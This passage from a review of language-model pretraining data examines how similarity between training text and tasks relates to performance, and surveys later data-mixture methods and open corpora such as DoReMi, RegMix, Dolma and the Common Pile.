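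Similarity did matter when the task stayed the same and only the language changed. Researchers tested Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the mostly English Pile dataset, on identifying which of two Stack Exchange forums a post came from. It did better on posts in English than on translations of the same posts, and its performance declined smoothly as the researchers translated more of each post.

The relationship between similarity and performance disappeared across different tasks. On the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of difficult tests, no measure of similarity had a statistically significant correlation with performance. For Pythia, the two strongest correlations ran the wrong way, with greater similarity going with worse performance. Within a task, the questions that the model answered correctly were no closer to the training text than the ones it got wrong.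 The measures were also inconsistent with one another.

One reason is that a task can be hard even when its language is familiar. When the researchers used the same kind of forum posts but asked whether the author had posted before or after noon, similarity barely changed, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

The study has less statistical power than its title suggests. It ran 30 statistical tests, covering six measures and five combinations of model and prompting, so each p-value had to be below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, to count as significant. For Flan-T5 XL, the best-performing model, the comparison of token pairs had correlations of −0.67 and −0.64, both in the expected direction. Their p-values of 0.005 and 0.007 missed this threshold, though either result would have been significant on its own. Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved the similarity hypothesis, and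 suggest that all the benchmark tests may have been so similar to both corpora that the remaining differences didn't matter.

*LMD3* (2024), which studies how performance depends on the density of related training data, responds that the right measure can explain a significant part of the variation. This is compatible with the earlier result, which covers only the measures the researchers tried.

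This result weakens the case for choosing sources merely because they resemble the task, and gives some support to collecting broadly. It doesn't show that targeted text is useless, because Yauney and colleagues compared finished models without changing their training data. Removing PubMed from the Pile, by contrast, did lower biomedical scores. As a next experiment, Yauney and colleagues suggest training models on corpora built to be more or less similar to a particular task.

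### Larger models, prompted tests and other languages

The models in the DataComp-LM mixing test and the Meta-rater comparison were slightly smaller than those in the domain experiments. There is some evidence that results from such small models hold at larger sizes. Li and colleagues ranked ten ways of preparing data at several scales, and the scores of their 1.4-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with those of models about five times larger. But this evidence only covers models up to 7 billion parameters, and most of the ten methods may differ in ways unrelated to mixing sources.

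Training length could matter more than model size. A run of about 30 billion tokens can use only the best web pages. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, and a developer who needs more must repeat text, accept worse pages or add other sources. The case for adding sources is therefore probably stronger in such long runs than in these short tests.

Longpre and colleagues also finetuned their models before testing them, whereas many people prompt language models without further training. In the preprint, Longpre and colleagues say they can't establish how well their findings carry over to prompting, but they suspect a strong correlation. The 2024 version omits that suspicion. DataComp-LM and Meta-rater both tested models without finetuning, which may explain some of the differences between their results and the Pile results.

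Finally, the domain experiments used only English corpora. Longpre and colleagues think the mixture matters even more for multilingual models, where developers must balance languages and may struggle to find enough good text in some of them. The forum experiment by Yauney and colleagues supports this concern, since changing the language was enough to make an easy task harder for a model trained mostly on English.

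## What later work on data mixtures and open datasets did

Removing a domain shows what a model loses without it, but developers also have to decide how much of each domain to include, and much of the later research studied that question. Several of its results agree with the domain experiments about the value of web text, but there is little sign that the experiments influenced this research. Later papers that cite the Guide mostly do so in passing.

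### From removing a domain to choosing its share

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, describe a data mixture as a list of weights, one for each of $n$ domains:

$$w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1, \qquad w_i \geq 0$$

Each weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that domain. The aim is to find the weights $w^*$ that produce the best model:

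$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} L(\theta(w))$$

Here $\theta(w)$ are the parameters of a model trained on the mixture $w$, and $L$ is the model's loss on text held back from training. Checking even one mixture requires training a whole model.

In terms of mixture weights, a domain ablation sets one domain's weight to zero and raises the others. The ten models in the domain experiments therefore tested ten mixtures, the Pile's own and nine with one domain missing. A developer can't use the results to decide whether to double or halve the share of web pages, because removing a domain can hurt performance even when that domain takes up too much of the corpus.

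One of the first methods for choosing the weights automatically was DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues released in May 2023. The Guide's preprint appeared in the same month, so neither project could have guided the other's experiments. DoReMi starts with a reference model and then trains a second small model, the proxy, while adjusting the weights. At each step it calculates the proxy's excess loss on every domain, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. In simplified form, the objective is

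$$\min_{\theta} \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on domain $i$. The weights move towards the domains where the proxy lags furthest behind, and the proxy then trains harder on those. Suppose its loss is 3.0 on web pages and 1.5 on code, while the reference model's losses are 2.7 and 1.45. The excess is 0.3 for web pages and 0.05 for code, so the weight of web pages rises. Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text, such as a list of serial numbers, is hard for any model to predict, and more training on it would be wasted.

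DoReMi averages the domain weights over the proxy model's training and uses the result for the large model. It is designed to avoid doing badly on any domain, rather than to score well on question-answering tests. Its weights are also specific to one set of domains, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, a developer who adds or drops a source has to run the whole procedure again.

### RegMix: predicting the best mixture

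Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, replaced the single proxy with hundreds of tiny models. They don't cite the Guide, but they worked with the same corpus. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures of the Pile's sources, some of them dominated by a few sources and others nearly even. Train a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a model's loss from its mixture. The simplest version is linear, $L = \omega_0 + \omega_1 w_1 + \dots + \omega_n w_n$. A more flexible version, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees.
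3. Use the regression to predict the loss for a huge number of other mixtures, which takes seconds, and average the 100 best.
4. Train the large model on that average.

Training all 512 tiny models took about 2% of the computing needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters. Using 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than using 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each. The domain experiments instead consisted of ten large runs. A regression over hundreds of runs is much less sensitive to luck in any one of them.

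The method assumes that a mixture that is good for a tiny model is also good for a large one. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, all with new mixtures. The order that LightGBM predicted had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match, and the linear version reached 0.88.

Across the 64 models, the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's Common Crawl text, had the strongest correlation with most test scores. For the common-sense test HellaSwag, the correlation was close to 1. The researchers had expected Wikipedia to be the best guide to a model's general ability. They suspect Pile-CC was better because Common Crawl covers so many topics. They therefore chose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on Pile-CC.

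The table below compares that mixture with the weights the Pile's creators recommended and with DoReMi's weights, both sets rescaled to the sources available to Liu and colleagues. It groups the sources by the Guide's domains and gives each domain's total weight.

| Domain | Pile's weights | DoReMi | RegMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | 14.2% | 74.3% | 87.0% |
| Wikipedia | 11.7% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
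| Books (Project Gutenberg only) | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PubMed | 24.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Academic | 14.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Code & Math | 19.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 10.2% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Social (without subtitles) | 2.8% | 4.4% | 7.8% |

Models with 1 billion parameters averaged 45.1 on 14 tests when trained with the Pile's weights, 46.8 with DoReMi's and 47.3 with RegMix's. A model trained only on Pile-CC, the Pile's web text, also averaged 46.8. Most of RegMix's improvement over the Pile's weights therefore came from using more web text. In a second evaluation, on nine tests and over five runs, RegMix averaged 41.5 and Pile-CC alone 41.2, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, so the benefit of the other sources is small and uncertain.

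This result agrees with the domain experiments that Common Crawl was the most valuable part of the Pile. The experiment used different tests and no finetuning, but it isn't completely independent evidence, because both teams used the same filtered web pages. It also counts against the advice to omit no source, since the weights of five sources, including GitHub and Stack Exchange, rounded to zero. As in the domain experiments, though, none of the tests involved programming.

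There is some reason to doubt the weights RegMix gave to individual sources. It gave 6.4% to Ubuntu IRC (technical chat logs), about seven times its share in the Pile's weights. PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, appeared to help with every other domain in the linear regression, yet RegMix gave it zero weight in the final mixture. Liu and colleagues think such results suggest that domains interact in ways people can't foresee. They may be right, but the test on 64 models checked only the ranking of whole mixtures, so it can't confirm the weight of any one source.

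### What the methods still cannot do

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned weights usually beat simple rules such as sampling each domain in proportion to its size. Many projects still prefer simple rules because they take almost no compute and give predictable results. The main weakness of learned weights is that they transfer poorly, so a mixture that works well for one model, set of domains or goal may not work for another.

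One reason is that the best mixture can change with the length of training. AutoScale, another of the methods in the survey, approximates the loss as

$$L(N, w) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[(N_i + w_i N)^{-\gamma_i} + \ell_i\right]$$

where $N$ is the total number of training tokens and $w_i N$ the number from domain $i$. $N_i$ is a head start, representing what the other domains teach the model about this one. The exponent $\gamma_i$ controls how quickly the loss falls, and $\ell_i$ is the level below which it can't fall.

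For two domains with no head start and exponents of 0.5 and 0.2, the formula gives the lowest loss on a budget of 2.8 units of text when 65% of the text comes from the first domain. With 173 units, the best share falls to 42%, because the model has already learned most of what it can from the first domain. Chen and colleagues give the real example of code and mathematics, which can speed up learning when there is little data. The benefit fades as the amount of data grows, and varied web text may then matter more.

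If so, RegMix's central assumption can't hold everywhere. Liu and colleagues tested it only up to 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, because a similar test with models three times larger would have cost too much. They also found that their mixture beat the Pile's weights for models of 7 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens, but this compared only two mixtures rather than testing the whole ranking.

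Another problem is that RegMix, like most of these methods, assumes an unlimited supply of text from every domain. If Common Crawl makes up 87% of the mixture, a run of 100 billion tokens needs 87 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, roughly twice what the Pile contained after Longpre and colleagues deduplicated it.

Some newer methods adjust the weights as the model learns instead of fixing them in advance. Online Data Mixing, for example, treats the domains like slot machines with unknown payouts and draws more often from those that have recently reduced the loss the most. Such methods have to keep their calculations simple to avoid slowing down training.

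### Dividing the web by topic and format

All of these methods need someone to define the domains first. Longpre and colleagues followed the usual practice of dividing text by source. This became less useful as developers moved to corpora drawn entirely from Common Crawl, where all the text has the same source.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, divided web pages in two other ways, into 24 topics, such as health or history, and into 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, trained small classifiers on those labels, and applied the classifiers to a corpus of 200 billion tokens. They cite the Guide among related work, as a study of toxicity, source composition and the age of data. They drew much more clearly on RegMix, adapting its method to choose how much weight to give each topic and format in the training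 data.

For each set of domains, the team trained 512 models with 50 million parameters. They looked for the mixture that would make a model best at predicting correct answers on two tests: MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and HellaSwag. They combined the two sets by multiplying their weights, so a page's chance of selection depended on both its topic and its format. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and tested them on nine tasks.

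| Selection of web pages | Average without mixing | Average with topic and format mixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No quality filter | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 56.1 |

Changing the mixture helped in every case, even when combined with a good quality filter. The gain extended beyond the two tests used to choose the weights. Without a filter, the average over the other seven tasks rose from 53.8 to 57.0.

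The study also partly answers how much of a source's value comes from its quality and how much from its subject matter, which the domain experiments left open. A quality filter also changes the mixture, because it keeps more pages on some topics than on others. Wettig and colleagues matched the mix of topics and formats that each filter produced, but picked pages at random within them. This reproduced 84% of the average gain from the FineWeb-Edu filter, but only 35% of the gain from the DCLM filter. Much of FineWeb-Edu's apparent quality may therefore come from its mix of topics and formats, which may also help explain why it was the most valuable dataset in the MobileLLM-R1 experiment.

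The best mixture depended heavily on the test. For MMLU it included much more science and academic writing, while for HellaSwag it included more tutorials and pages about hobbies, home and fashion. Testing the Guide's explanation for its Academic result would require finding the academic pages in a web corpus, which the labels would also make easy.

### Variety in open datasets

While these teams were looking for better weights, others were building corpora that anyone could inspect. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe an English corpus of about 3 trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. It combines six kinds of source:

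| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar (academic papers) | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4.3 | 0.1% |

In the Dolma paper, Soldaini and colleagues cite the Guide twice, once as an example of why researchers need open data to study how a corpus affects a model, and once when discussing the filtering of toxic text. They don't cite it to explain their choice of sources, which they based on earlier corpora so that others could use Dolma to study typical language models.

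They did use ablations, but mainly to decide how to clean and format text. For each decision, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on up to 150 billion tokens and compared it with a baseline. In one experiment, Reddit posts and comments worked better as separate documents than as reassembled conversations. In another, a strict filter for toxic and sexual content led to better scores than a lenient one, but it removed about a third of the web text, so the team chose the lenient filter to keep the corpus large enough.

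In the experiment closest to the Guide's question, the team trained identical models, each on a sample of a different corpus (Dolma, the Pile and four others), and measured how well each model predicted text from hundreds of varied sources. The models trained on the Pile and Dolma did well, while those trained only on web pages did clearly worse. In RegMix, web pages alone beat the Pile's mixture, but that study tested models on common-sense and school-science questions. Having seen unusual kinds of text helps a model predict text from hundreds of sources, all counted equally, but mostly doesn't help it answer such questions. The case for variety is therefore stronger for a developer who wants a model to handle many kinds of text than for one who wants high scores on the usual tests.

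Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used many sources in *The Common Pile v0.1* for a more practical reason. They accepted only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, which rules out most of the web. To collect 8 terabytes, they drew on 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, patents, court decisions, old books, open textbooks, code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Shayne Longpre is a co-author, but the team set the mixture using its own experiments.

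In those experiments, the team trained a model on each of the larger sources alone and gave more weight to sources whose models scored well. This is almost the reverse of a domain ablation, which leaves one source out. Training on single sources is a direct way to find weak ones, but it can undervalue a source that is poor by itself and useful in combination. The team also tried MixMin, an automatic method, but it did no better than the weights they had set by hand.

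In tests using models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens, the resulting mixture beat three earlier openly licensed corpora on every test and the Pile on all but two. FineWeb, a well-filtered web corpus, was better on most tests. The Common Pile model came first on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, but was much weaker than the FineWeb model on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports.

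In the domain experiments, removing Common Crawl from the Pile lowered the Common Sense score more than any other, which fits the weakness of a corpus with little general web text. But it also lowered the Academic score, while the Common Pile model did very well on school science. This may be because web pages substituted for educational text that the Pile lacked and that the Common Pile gets from open textbooks.

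The team also trained two larger models with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests and was especially good at code. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 and similar models, although it went through some sources up to 16 times. Both were well behind Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Openly licensed text can therefore match the unlicensed corpora of 2023 at the same scale, but there may not be enough of it for much longer training runs.

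### The loss of Books3

The domain experiments on books are the hardest to follow up. Books3, which made up most of the Guide's Books domain, became the subject of lawsuits over training AI on copyrighted work. Soldaini and colleagues left it out of Dolma for that reason, and Kandpal and colleagues report that copyright complaints led to takedowns of the Pile itself.

By the time of RegMix, only 17 of the Pile's 22 sources were available without copyright problems. The missing five were Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenWebText2 and the two subtitle collections. RegMix's experiments therefore left out OpenWeb and most of Books, two of the three domains that Longpre and colleagues considered most valuable. The results support their finding about Common Crawl but can't confirm or contradict their findings about the other two domains.

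Later open corpora use books that are free to share, but these are fewer or older. Dolma is almost twenty times as large as the corpus in the domain experiments, but it has only 6 billion tokens of books, from Project Gutenberg, compared with about 11 billion in the experiments. The Common Pile adds scanned books from before 1929 and modern open-access titles, many of them academic.

It isn't clear that such books have the same value. Longpre and colleagues removed all three book collections at once, so their result doesn't show whether the benefit came from the recent books in Books3 or would also come from old novels. RegMix gave Project Gutenberg a tiny weight, which is a slight reason for doubt, but that weight only reflects how little those books helped a model predict web pages.
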